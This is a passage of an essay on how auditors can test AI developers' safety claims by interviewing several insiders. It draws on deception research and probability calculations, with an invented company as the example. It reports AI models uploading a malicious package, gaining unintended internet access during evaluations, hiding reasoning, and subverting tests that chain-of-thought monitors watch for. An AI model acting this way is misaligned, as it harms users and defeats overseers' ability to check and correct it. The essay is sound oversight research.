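# Detecting misleading safety claims by questioning several people inside an AI company

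## Misleading safety claims and the limits of judging one speaker

An AI developer knows far more about its models than anyone outside the company. Around the time it releases a model, it usually publishes a document, often a "system card" or a "risk report", containing safety claims, which are statements about what the model can do, how staff trained and tested it, what protections exist and who approved its release. Customers, regulators and investors rely on these claims but can seldom test them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company "softened or withheld" its negative findings.

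An overseer is anyone who checks such a claim from outside the company, such as an auditor, independent evaluator, regulator or inspector. Overseers can examine the company's records and question insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and officers with first-hand knowledge of the company's work. Detectives, financial auditors and weapons inspectors have long questioned several people about the same matter and compared their answers with each other and with documents, but overseers of AI companies have only begun to do so. How well this method works depends on whether the claim concerns a fact that some insider could know.

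### What developers claim

Many safety claims report a test. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that an automated assessment had found a "low" level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, meaning such things as deception or helping a user do harm. Test results can also be unwelcome. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Insiders can know which tests staff ran, on which version of the model, and which results they left out. But the tests and reported scores can change after release. Weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added scores on the new versions. Insiders' memories also cannot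 settle whether a score deserves the word "low", because that is a judgement.

Other claims describe how the company made the model. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that the company was still "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The facts behind such a claim are recorded in code and known to the people who wrote it.

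Descriptions of safeguards usually cover what the public version of a model will not do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, additional safeguards prevent that model from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An engineer can know whether such a safeguard exists, when it went live and which traffic bypasses it, but not whether it will withstand an attack nobody has tried.

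Claims that staff followed a procedure are the easiest to ask about. Anthropic stated in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, that it checks training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for flaws before training begins. Whether someone checked a given environment is a yes-or-no question. Anthropic also conceded that it had not measured how well the check works and that some faulty environments had not been caught, so an environment may be flawed even if staff truthfully say they checked it.

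A developer may also state that it did not observe something. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had found no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text. Insiders can know whether anyone saw a sign of this and how hard anyone looked, but perhaps none of them knows whether the model does it.

Anthropic's experience shows how far an employee's honest account can be from what happened. The company described an incident in which Mythos 5 went to extensive lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and considered it more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that models in one of the company's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that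 staff did not notice until a large retrospective review. Before that review, an employee could honestly have said that they had seen no such thing. It would have been better to ask who had checked whether the test machines could reach the internet.

### Lies, omissions, exaggerations and errors

A misleading claim leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief that matters to risk, whether or not anyone lied. Lying is narrower because it depends on what the speaker believes. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), a review of deception research, defines deception as an act intended to give another person a belief that the deceiver considers false, so someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied. The difference may matter a lot under a law against false safety statements, but it matters less to a person relying on the claim.

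An omission can mislead even when every sentence in a text is true. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left the platforms out of its assessment, and in August the company revised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The cause was apparently an honest error, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging. A claim can be both an omission and an error, because "omission" describes the text and "error" describes what its writers knew.

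A safety claim is exaggerated when its wording is more confident than the evidence supports. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and had it review the August report. According to The Next Web, the review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic called the criticism fair. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, likewise wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that some of Anthropic's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident", though it agreed that the overall risk was low. Insiders can report what evidence was available and whether colleagues objected to the wording, but they can't state as fact how confident the wording should have been.

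A safety claim may be misleading even if nobody at the company has a bad motive. In the risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Claude Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. It added that "internal miscommunications" about the subject had become clear only when METR asked.

An overseer cannot check a forecast against an outcome that has not happened yet. For example, before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that advanced cybersecurity work would initially be open only to a group of testers. An overseer could still ask insiders whether that plan existed and whether the people in charge believed in it. If a company later changes its plan for good reasons, the original forecast was not a lie.

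### An invented developer and its claim

Suppose a developer called Larkfield writes in a system card, "We never rewarded or punished the model's chain of thought during training." Larkfield is invented, but real companies publish similar claims.

Evaluators read a model's chain of thought for signs of unsafe intentions. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests on its code. Training can make this evidence unreliable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. On each attempt, or episode, it writes its reasoning and then answers or acts. Code then computes a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards whatever earned more. If the reward code receives only the answer, training does not directly reward or penalise what the reasoning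 says. If the code also receives the reasoning, a model that writes "I will fake this result" may lose reward for it. Training may then teach the model to leave out such sentences but still fake results, so even thousands of clean transcripts from it would be much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

This has happened by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had passed chains of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and that the same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes a smaller, separate error in one of those models and the miscommunication over Opus 4. According to Webull's account of the August report, Anthropic then found such leakage in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with an estimated lower bound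 of 2.7% of episodes. Larkfield could easily be wrong even if it published its sentence in good faith.

A training engineer at Larkfield would know the reward code for the environments he or she built. At Anthropic, the 8% error affected three areas (operating a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments), so an engineer who worked only on other tasks could have honestly denied it. Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it.

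The safety team would know what it had asked the engineers to avoid and how much its own tests relied on the reasoning. Managers would know whether anyone had raised a doubt and how it was handled. Communications staff might never have seen the reward code, but they could know that an early draft read "to our knowledge we did not" and who shortened it to "never".

All of this assumes that somebody looked. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would likely have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected one is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. If the error affected only 0.01% of episodes, the same inspection would miss it 99 times in 100. If Larkfield's error affected 8% of episodes, "nobody knew" is believable only if nobody had looked properly, or if whoever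 looked didn't know that the reasoning was supposed to be absent.

The claim also needs more precise wording before anyone answers for it. Besides the technical error, Anthropic listed another exception to its rule against training on the chain of thought. It had used filters with access to the reasoning to select some transcripts of earlier models, then trained the new model on data based on those transcripts. One honest engineer would call that punishing bad reasoning, while another would say that no reward was involved. The question "Did any reward code or data filter receive the reasoning text?" leaves less room for differing interpretations.

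### Watching one speaker

Suppose the overseer meets only Larkfield's head of training, who repeats the claim calmly and without hesitation. That calm is very weak evidence that the claim is true. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had judged, without special aids or training, whether someone was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

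If judges call 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, a verdict of "lying" is weak evidence, because it is only about 1.2 times as probable when the speaker lies as when the speaker is honest. An overseer who put the chance of a lie at 20% before the meeting should raise it only to about 23% after such a verdict. Hartwig and Bond note that police officers and other presumed experts do about as badly as lay people.

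Lies are hard to detect largely because liars behave much like people telling the truth. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues to deception, such as eye contact and smiling. According to Hartwig and Bond's summary, most had no link to lying and the rest generally had a weak one. Some studies have reported much larger effects, but Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show that many of these may be greatly inflated. When studies are small and journals prefer positive findings, the published estimates are disproportionately those that chance has inflated.

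Observers also have firm ideas about how liars behave. Hartwig and Bond's earlier *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a strong correlation (r = .59) between how incompetent a speaker seems and how deceptive people judge them to be. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh coded more than 1,100 utterances from a game in which players could lie at will, and found that speakers were more likely to show the common signs listeners associate with lying when they were telling the truth. An overseer who relies on such signs will tend to trust a practised spokesperson more than an awkward engineer.

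The case for judging demeanour is somewhat better than the 54% figure suggests. Across 144 samples, Hartwig and Bond found that statistical combinations of several cues, some of them drawn from the content of speech, could separate lies from truths with nearly 70% accuracy. The figure was stable across settings, although critics had objected that students with nothing at stake make poor stand-ins for real suspects. If it held equally for lies and truths, a verdict of "lying" would move the overseer from 20% to about 37%, a useful gain. But a formula may not carry over to new people. One combination of facial and verbal signs had predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy in high-stakes cases, but UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that it failed when the researcher ten Brinke tried it on new cases. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best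 heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had more success by telling people to judge only how detailed an account was, a cue that comes from what a person says rather than from nerves or eye contact.

A perfect lie detector would still miss much of what went wrong in the real cases. If Larkfield's reward code received the reasoning in three environments and the head of training never heard about it, their denial would be false but sincere, so the detector would find no lie.

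An overseer can still judge the content of the answers, and has some control over how they are produced. Overseers can question several insiders separately about the same matter and compare what they say. They can also ask a relevant question that an honest person can answer from memory but that a group with a prepared story is unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who first looked at the reward code's input, and why. An overseer who already has evidence, such as a configuration file from one of the three environments, can withhold it until the head of training has given an account.

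## What agreement and contradiction between insiders prove

Suppose the overseer questions five people at Larkfield, one at a time, about whether any reward code received the model's reasoning. The argument for comparing their answers assumes that several of them know the fact and that they answer independently. Those who tell the truth will tend to agree because they are describing the same events, whereas those who lie would each have to invent the same story. Agreement therefore supports Larkfield's claim, and contradiction counts against it.

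Between-person consistency is the degree to which people questioned separately agree about the same matter. Its value as evidence depends on whether each step of the argument holds, and a small calculation shows how much difference this makes.

### What five answers are worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the probability of an observation if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. A ratio above 1 counts against the claim, a ratio below 1 supports it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. To apply the ratio, the overseer converts the initial probability that the claim is false into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

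Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% chance that Larkfield's claim is false, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Each interviewee has a 30% chance of contradicting the claim if it is false, and a 5% chance of contradicting it by mistake if it is true. These numbers are invented.

If the claim is true, the chance that none of the five contradicts it is 0.95⁵, or 0.774. If it is false, the chance is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The likelihood ratio for five answers without a contradiction is 0.168 / 0.774, or 0.217. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.111 by this ratio gives odds of 0.024, so the chance that the claim is false falls from 10% to about 2.4%.

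The chance of at least one contradiction is 0.832 if the claim is false and 0.226 if it is true. The ratio of these chances is 3.7, so finding a contradiction raises a 10% probability that the claim is false to about 29%.

If a single interviewee does not contradict the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.95, or 0.74, which lowers a 10% probability that the claim is misleading only to about 7.6%. The head of training's denial would therefore be weak reassurance even if the overseer had no worries about demeanour.

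"At least one contradiction" is a crude summary, though, because the number of contradictions matters a great deal:

| Interviewees who contradict the claim | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is false, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 16.8% | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| One | 20.4% | 36.0% | 1.8 | 16% |
| Two | 2.1% | 30.9% | 14 | 62% |
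| Three or more | 0.1% | 16.3% | 141 | 94% |

If one of five insiders contradicts a safety claim, that is a reason to ask more questions, but it proves little, because the chance that someone makes an honest mistake grows with the number of people questioned. If two of the five contradict the claim, it is more likely false than true.

Coaching is preparation that changes what an interviewee says, rather than refreshing their memory or explaining the procedure. If coaching cuts the chance that an interviewee contradicts a false claim from 0.3 to 0.05, every ratio in the table becomes 1, and the chance that the claim is false stays at 10% whatever the five people say. If coaching only halves the chance of a contradiction to 0.15, five answers without one still lower the chance that the claim is false from 10% to about 6%.

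### Whether the interviewees know

The calculation assumes that all five people could know the fact. Suppose only two of them ever worked on reward code, and the other three would give the same answers whether the claim was true or false. Five denials would then lower the probability from 10% to only 5.7%, the same as denials from those two alone.

The problem is worse if the leak was an accident that nobody noticed. All five people will then honestly deny it, as often as they would if it had never happened, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. An overseer can partly guard against this by asking each person what they worked on and checked before asking whether the claim is true. "I never saw that happen" is some evidence if it comes from an engineer who inspected the reward code's input, but almost none if it comes from one who never opened the file.

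### Whether they answer independently

Insiders' answers are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one insider's answer doesn't help predict another's. This independence justifies multiplying 0.7 by itself five times. Interviewing people separately stops them from hearing each other's answers on the day, but it can't undo what they already have in common.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that use the same evidence, sources that have conferred, and sources with the same background. Three engineers at Larkfield may have read the same internal page, which says that the reward code strips out the reasoning. They may have discussed the question over lunch. Or they may all have learned to use "reward" in a sense that excludes data filters.

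Pilditch and colleagues work through an example in which two friends predict a storm. The listener starts at 50%, and a weather report is right 80% of the time. One friend's prediction raises the listener's belief to 68%. If the second friend agrees after reading a different weather report, the belief rises to 82%, but if both friends read the same report, it rises only to 76%. The figures imply that each friend passes on a report correctly 80% of the time. Additional friends passing on the same report cannot raise the belief above 80%, because they only make the listener surer of what the report said.

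The same thing happens with Larkfield's internal page. Suppose that when a claim of this kind is false, there is a 20% chance that everyone has absorbed the same wrong account and contradicts the claim no more often than if it were true. Five answers without a contradiction then lower the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 4.0%, instead of to 2.4%. The difference grows with the number of interviews. If twenty independent interviewees all supported the claim, the chance that it was false would be about 1 in 4,000. With the 20% chance of a shared wrong account, it would stay above about 2.2% however many people were interviewed.

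Dependence between insiders also limits the value of their numerical estimates, such as engineers' guesses at the share of episodes affected. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, where all the estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, averaging n estimates is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, estimates from five engineers are worth about 1.7 independent estimates, and estimates from a thousand are worth just under two.

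Shared mistakes can also make a true claim look false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that honest staff all misread the overseer's question, in which case each has a 30% chance of contradicting a true claim. If two of five staff contradict the claim, the probability that it is false rises from 10% to about 41%, compared with 62% when honest mistakes are independent. An overseer who hears the same surprising answer twice should check that the question was clear before treating the second answer as confirmation.

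*Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) argues that dependent sources can sometimes be more informative than independent ones. This could matter when insiders disagree, because an engineer who has read a colleague's denial and contradicts it anyway may have a specific reason for doing so. The overseer might therefore interview the engineers separately first, and only then show one engineer's answer to another.

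If a manager tells the overseer, "I asked both engineers and they said no," the strength of that evidence depends on how the manager combined the two answers and whether the manager knew that the engineers had conferred. Pilditch and colleagues show that the standard tool for such problems, a network of conditional probabilities, cannot calculate this strength, because the analyst has to supply the numbers that the network was meant to produce. An overseer can avoid the problem by talking to the engineers directly.

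### Whether a false story is hard to share

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for believing witnesses who agree. He imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may be weak evidence by itself, but a false witness has very many stories to choose from, so two liars would match only by luck. Lewis compared this to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a large lot. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, a 2026 paper on legal proof, applies similar reasoning to courts. According to the paper, an eyewitness whose odd story would clear the defendant may arouse suspicion, but a second independent witness with the same story can add more than either would alone.

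The argument doesn't apply to a plain denial. If the overseer asks, "Did any reward code receive the reasoning?", two liars will both say no without coordinating, because "no" is the only obvious false answer and is also the answer in the system card.

Lewis's reasoning is useful when the overseer asks about particulars, such as who first looked at the reward code's input. Suppose two honest people would name the same person half the time, and two people improvising a lie would name the same person one time in 20. If they agree, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, and the chance that the claim is false falls from 10% to 1.1%. If they disagree, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the chance rises only to about 17%. Agreement on a hard detail should reassure the overseer far more than disagreement should alarm them, because honest people often forget or misremember such details. But the gain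 disappears if the group rehearsed that detail. The next section covers how consistent real liars are.

Some philosophers have tried to measure how striking an agreement is. One measure divides the chance that two statements are both true by what that chance would be if they were unrelated. When both people say the same thing, this equals 1 divided by the prior chance that it is true. If two insiders name the same engineer, who had a 1 in 100 chance of being the right one, their agreement scores 100. If they both say "someone in training", which had a 1 in 2 chance, it scores 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* contrasts this with a measure of overlap, which gives both pairs of statements the same top score because each pair agrees completely.

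Lewis also held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses is sufficient by itself. Erik Olsson later proved that Lewis was right under the usual definition of independence. A witness with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of 1s still gives 1. Michael Huemer has since argued for other definitions, under which the proof fails. But the calculation above uses the usual definition, so an overseer who relies on that calculation should accept Olsson's result. If ten members of Larkfield's communications staff repeat whatever the system card says, their agreement adds no evidence for its claims.

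No measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent, credible and equally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this follows from two results. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of stories for which the more probable story changes with the reliability of the witnesses, and Olsson proved a similar result for just two witnesses who say the same thing. Some computer simulations suggest that more coherent sets may still be more probable in most cases. But an overseer comparing Larkfield with another developer can't rely on coherence alone, and also needs to ask how plausible each claim was to begin with and how much each interviewee could know.

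### When agreement is too good to be true

Very strong agreement can be a reason for doubt. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated what happens when a group of witnesses picks a suspect out of a police line-up. They used error rates from an experiment, in which witnesses identified a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But occasionally the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

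If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent and one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. If one line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Witnesses at a fair line-up often fail to recognise even a guilty person, so a long run of identifications without a failure is very unlikely, and a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn.

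The same thing can happen at Larkfield if coaching removes honest mistakes as well as admissions. With the earlier numbers, suppose that in 20% of cases where the claim is false, the company has given everyone a script that they follow perfectly. Five answers without a contradiction then lower the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 4.6%. Nine lower it to 3.9%, but further unanimous answers raise it. At 32 it is back above 10%, so the claim looks slightly worse than it did before the interviews, because honest staff would have only a 19% chance of giving that many answers without a mistake.

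Few overseers will interview 32 people about one claim, but five people who each answer ten detailed questions have fifty chances to make a mistake. If their answers don't differ on any date, name or sequence, the overseer has reason to ask how they prepared. But the calculation assumes that honest people make mistakes independently and that companies script their staff mainly when they have something to hide. If truthful companies script their staff as often as deceptive ones, perfect agreement is little evidence either way.

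### When insiders want the same thing

So far the interviewees have had no stake in what the overseer decides. Economists drop that assumption in models of "cheap talk", where informed people send messages to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them all. The listener cannot verify the messages, and sending one does not itself help or hurt the sender. A biased sender will slant the message, so a sensible listener discounts it, and information is lost even if nobody is confused.

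*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. In the model, hearing the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, because each then has a reason to correct the other's exaggerations. Even then, a single round of advice cannot reveal everything the experts know, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can. At Larkfield, the overseer could allow rebuttal by putting the head of safety's objections to the release manager and then taking the reply back to the head of safety.

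*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when a decision has more than one dimension, two or more experts can usually reveal the whole truth, however much their interests conflict with the listener's. Suppose the overseer must decide how long to delay Larkfield's release and how much monitoring to require. The release manager cares only about keeping the delay short, and the head of monitoring cares only about getting a bigger budget. The overseer can rely on the release manager's answers about monitoring and the head of monitoring's answers about delay, since neither gains by distorting those. In Battaglini's general model, the listener also uses each expert's information in directions where that expert has no reason to mislead.

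This requires the overseer to know what each insider wants. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies a listener who is unsure of the direction and strength of each sender's bias and can choose only from a limited set of policies. Under those conditions, full revelation is possible in some cases but not in others. Honest error is another obstacle. In some models, the senders tell the truth because the listener will punish any mismatch with a decision that both senders dislike. Such a listener would also punish honest people who contradict each other by mistake.

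Employees of one AI company fit these models badly. If most of Larkfield's staff own shares in it and hope to be promoted there, a finding that delays the release or lowers the company's value will cost nearly all of them money. Krishna and Morgan found no benefit in a second expert in such a situation. The models also assume that each sender knows the relevant facts, but each insider usually knows only some of them. But the models also leave out some things that help an overseer. Insiders may care about honesty or safety for its own sake, some lies carry penalties, and the overseer can compare answers with records. It therefore helps to look for insiders whose interests differ, such as a former employee with no shares, a contractor, or a safety researcher whose warnings a manager overruled.

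Fear of retaliation can silence even employees who would like to speak. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models an employer who can commit several offences, each seen by a different employee. Employees risk retaliation, especially if their accusations fail. Suppose the penalty is severe and a judge convicts whenever it seems likely enough that the employer committed at least one offence, without having to say which. In the model, conviction then ends up requiring an accusation from every witness. With two possible witnesses, the employer therefore commits at most one offence. Whoever sees it expects to be the only accuser, and so has good reason to keep quiet. This makes the reports less informative, and adding witnesses makes even their combined reports less informative.

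Pei and Strulovici find that reports become much more informative if the judge considers each accusation separately. A lower penalty can also help, because a single accusation may then be enough to convict. Their model covers deliberate wrongdoing, so an overseer can learn little from it about accidental leaks. But a company that wanted to hide something could limit how many people saw it, so an overseer who waited for a second complaint might never receive one. It would be safer to investigate each specific report, such as "the reward code for office tasks received the reasoning", on its own evidence.

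### How leniency changes the incentive to stay silent

Firms that secretly agree to fix prices all lose if the truth comes out. Competition authorities have responded mainly with leniency, which reduces or cancels the penalty for the first firm to report the cartel. *Cartels and Leniency*, by Spagnolo and Marvão, describes this as a powerful tool for getting firms to come forward. Leniency gives each member a reason to confess and a reason to fear that another member will confess first.

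An invented example shows how this might work with individuals. Two Larkfield managers know that the claim about the chain of thought is false. If the truth comes out, each will pay a penalty of 100 and lose 50 in share value. If both keep quiet, there is a 20% chance that the overseer finds out anyway, so silence costs each of them 30 on average. Without leniency, confessing costs 150 for certain, so neither will confess.

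Now suppose the first manager to confess escapes the penalty. A manager who is sure the other will keep quiet still prefers silence, because confessing costs 50 in lost share value and silence costs 30. But if the other confesses with probability q, silence costs 30 + 120q and confessing costs 50 + 50q, assuming each is equally likely to be first when both confess. Confessing is therefore cheaper once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If five managers know the secret, each needs to believe only that every colleague has a little over an 8% chance of confessing. If the managers owned no shares, confessing would be cheaper whatever they believed about each other.

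Leniency also affects the value of the interviews. Suppose it raises the chance that an insider contradicts a false claim from 0.3 to 0.5, but also tempts a few people to invent a confession, which raises the chance of contradicting a true claim from 0.05 to 0.06. Five answers without a contradiction then lower the probability that the claim is false from 10% to about 0.5%, compared with 2.4% without leniency. At least one contradiction still raises it to about 29%. In this example, leniency helps the overseer mainly by making the absence of contradictions much more reassuring.

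That benefit depends on interviewees knowing that they have something to confess. An engineer who believes that the reward code never received the reasoning will not respond to an offer of immunity. Generous terms can also do harm. Spagnolo and Marvão warn that authorities may use leniency to win many convictions while weakening deterrence, because successful applicants receive smaller penalties. An overseer who forgave every late confession would give Larkfield's managers less reason to correct the system card before anyone asked.

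## Experiments that compare separate accounts

The calculation above assumed that an insider is six times as likely to contradict a false claim as a true one. Psychologists have tested whether liars contradict each other more than honest people do. In a typical experiment, some pairs of volunteers have lunch together, while other pairs do something else and agree to say they had lunch. An interviewer then questions each person alone, and the researchers score how well the two accounts match. When the questions are obvious, liars' accounts often match as well as honest people's, and sometimes better. Less obvious questions can expose liars, but not reliably.

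### Four kinds of consistency

An account can be consistent or inconsistent with itself (within-statement consistency), with the same person's account on another occasion (between-statement consistency), with another person's account (between-person consistency, which researchers call within-group consistency), or with records and other evidence (statement-evidence consistency). If Larkfield's head of training says on Monday that two teams wrote reward code and on Friday that three did, the statements are inconsistent with each other. If a configuration file lists four teams, both are also inconsistent with the evidence.

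The meta-analyses in *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pool 257 results from 52 studies, with about 4,370 participants. They express each difference as g, the gap between the average scores of truth-tellers and liars divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. The last column below converts g to a percentage, assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. This percentage would be 50% if consistency had nothing to do with lying.

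| Kind of consistency | g | Chance that a random truth-teller (or honest group) is more consistent than a random liar (or lying group) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Between-statement | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between-person | 0.39 | 61% |
| Statement-evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The within-statement difference was fragile and came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. The data on between-statement consistency were almost ten times as probable under no difference between liars and truth-tellers as under a difference. The between-person figure of 0.39 was not statistically significant, and the data were about equally compatible with a difference and with none. Only statement-evidence consistency separated liars from truth-tellers well, particularly when interviewers initially withheld their evidence.

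An overseer who must choose between a sixth interview and a set of training logs should therefore probably take the logs. Police officers seem to have similar priorities. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* (Deeb, 2017) surveyed 71 of them and found they were most likely to look for conflicts between a statement and the evidence, and least likely to look for conflicts within a single statement.

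The between-person average is so uncertain partly because experiments have pointed in opposite directions.

### Why liars can agree better than honest people

In *Partners in crime*, Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson (2003) interviewed each member of ten honest pairs and ten lying pairs twice about an alibi. The lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did. Individual liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent between interviews, though the truth-tellers added more new details in the second.

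Twenty pairs is a small sample, but *Partners under pressure* (Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2017) later also found that lying pairs were considerably more consistent than honest ones. In its lying pairs, one person was the culprit and the other only supplied an alibi. This is closer to what might happen in a company, where a colleague may cover for a mistake without having made it.

Granhag and Strömwall proposed an explanation in 1999, the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars know that a contradiction could expose them, so they settle on a story and repeat it. Truth-tellers rebuild the event from memory each time, forgetting some details, recovering others and changing a few. Two honest people may also have noticed different things.

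Suppose three Larkfield engineers honestly describe a meeting last spring about reward code. One remembers a discussion of office tasks, another remembers an argument about deadlines, and the third gets the month wrong. Three engineers who had invented the meeting would probably all give the same month, because they would have agreed on it beforehand.

*Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of groups and found support for this account in what participants said about their strategies. Lying groups preferred a simple, rather vague story that left little room for contradiction. Honest groups preferred to tell everything, and were less likely to prepare because they expected the truth to be obvious.

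That contrast may be too neat, since it relies on people's own reports. For her thesis, *Come lie with me*, Sakrisvold (2022) observed pairs while they prepared for their interviews. The liars did try to agree on a simple, consistent story, and the honest pairs did care about being truthful and detailed, but the honest pairs also worked on establishing a story. An overseer who learns that two Larkfield engineers talked before their interviews has reason to treat their answers as less independent, but little reason to think they are lying.

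#### Minor details

In the 2017 alibi experiment, both honest and lying pairs agreed less about less noticeable details, but agreement fell considerably more among the honest pairs. An overseer who tries to expose a prepared story by asking about small details, such as which day someone fixed a bug, could therefore make honest engineers look worse than dishonest ones.

Interviews with one person at a time provide similar evidence. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, describe an earlier experiment in which their team interviewed 24 liars and 24 truth-tellers twice, a week apart. Consistency between interviews separated the groups better on questions about the central facts than on questions about peripheral details, contrary to what the team had expected. At Larkfield, the route by which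 text reached the reward code is central to an engineer's work, while the date of a particular change usually isn't.

#### Overlap and contradiction

Two accounts can differ a lot without contradicting each other. One engineer might list the environments for office tasks and mathematics, while another lists those for mathematics and web browsing, and both lists could be true. But if one engineer says that the reward code for office tasks received the reasoning and the other says it didn't, at least one of them is wrong.

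The experiments do not directly give an overseer the numbers needed for the earlier Larkfield calculation. That calculation counts contradictions, whereas Sakrisvold notes that studies of between-person consistency have mostly measured overlap. Honest pairs may overlap less than lying pairs because they say more and notice different things, but that wouldn't make them more likely to contradict each other.

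Contradictions deserve more attention than gaps. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details they gave both times were 95% accurate, those they left out the second time were 93% accurate, and those they added the second time were 87% accurate. Contradictory details were only 49% accurate, roughly what one would expect if one version in each conflicting pair was right. An engineer who remembers something new in a second interview is therefore probably adding accurate information, and the overseer should welcome it.

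People already seem to distinguish contradiction from low overlap. In Sakrisvold's study, readers of written cases found contradictory statements less believable than consistent ones, but did not find statements less believable merely because they overlapped little. Yet comparing accounts does not make people good at detecting lies. Vernham and colleagues report that observers in a 2003 study of adult pairs were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time, depending on the conditions. Observers tended to do better when they judged after each interview than when they waited until the end, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

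### Asking what the group did not rehearse

A prepared story protects liars only against questions they foresaw. An interviewer can exploit this by working out what such a story would have to cover. At Larkfield, it would certainly cover whether the reward code received the reasoning. The interviewer asks about that first, to get each person's main account on record, and then asks questions about the same event that the group probably didn't prepare for. In experiments, these questions have usually been about where things were, the order of events, or how people planned them.

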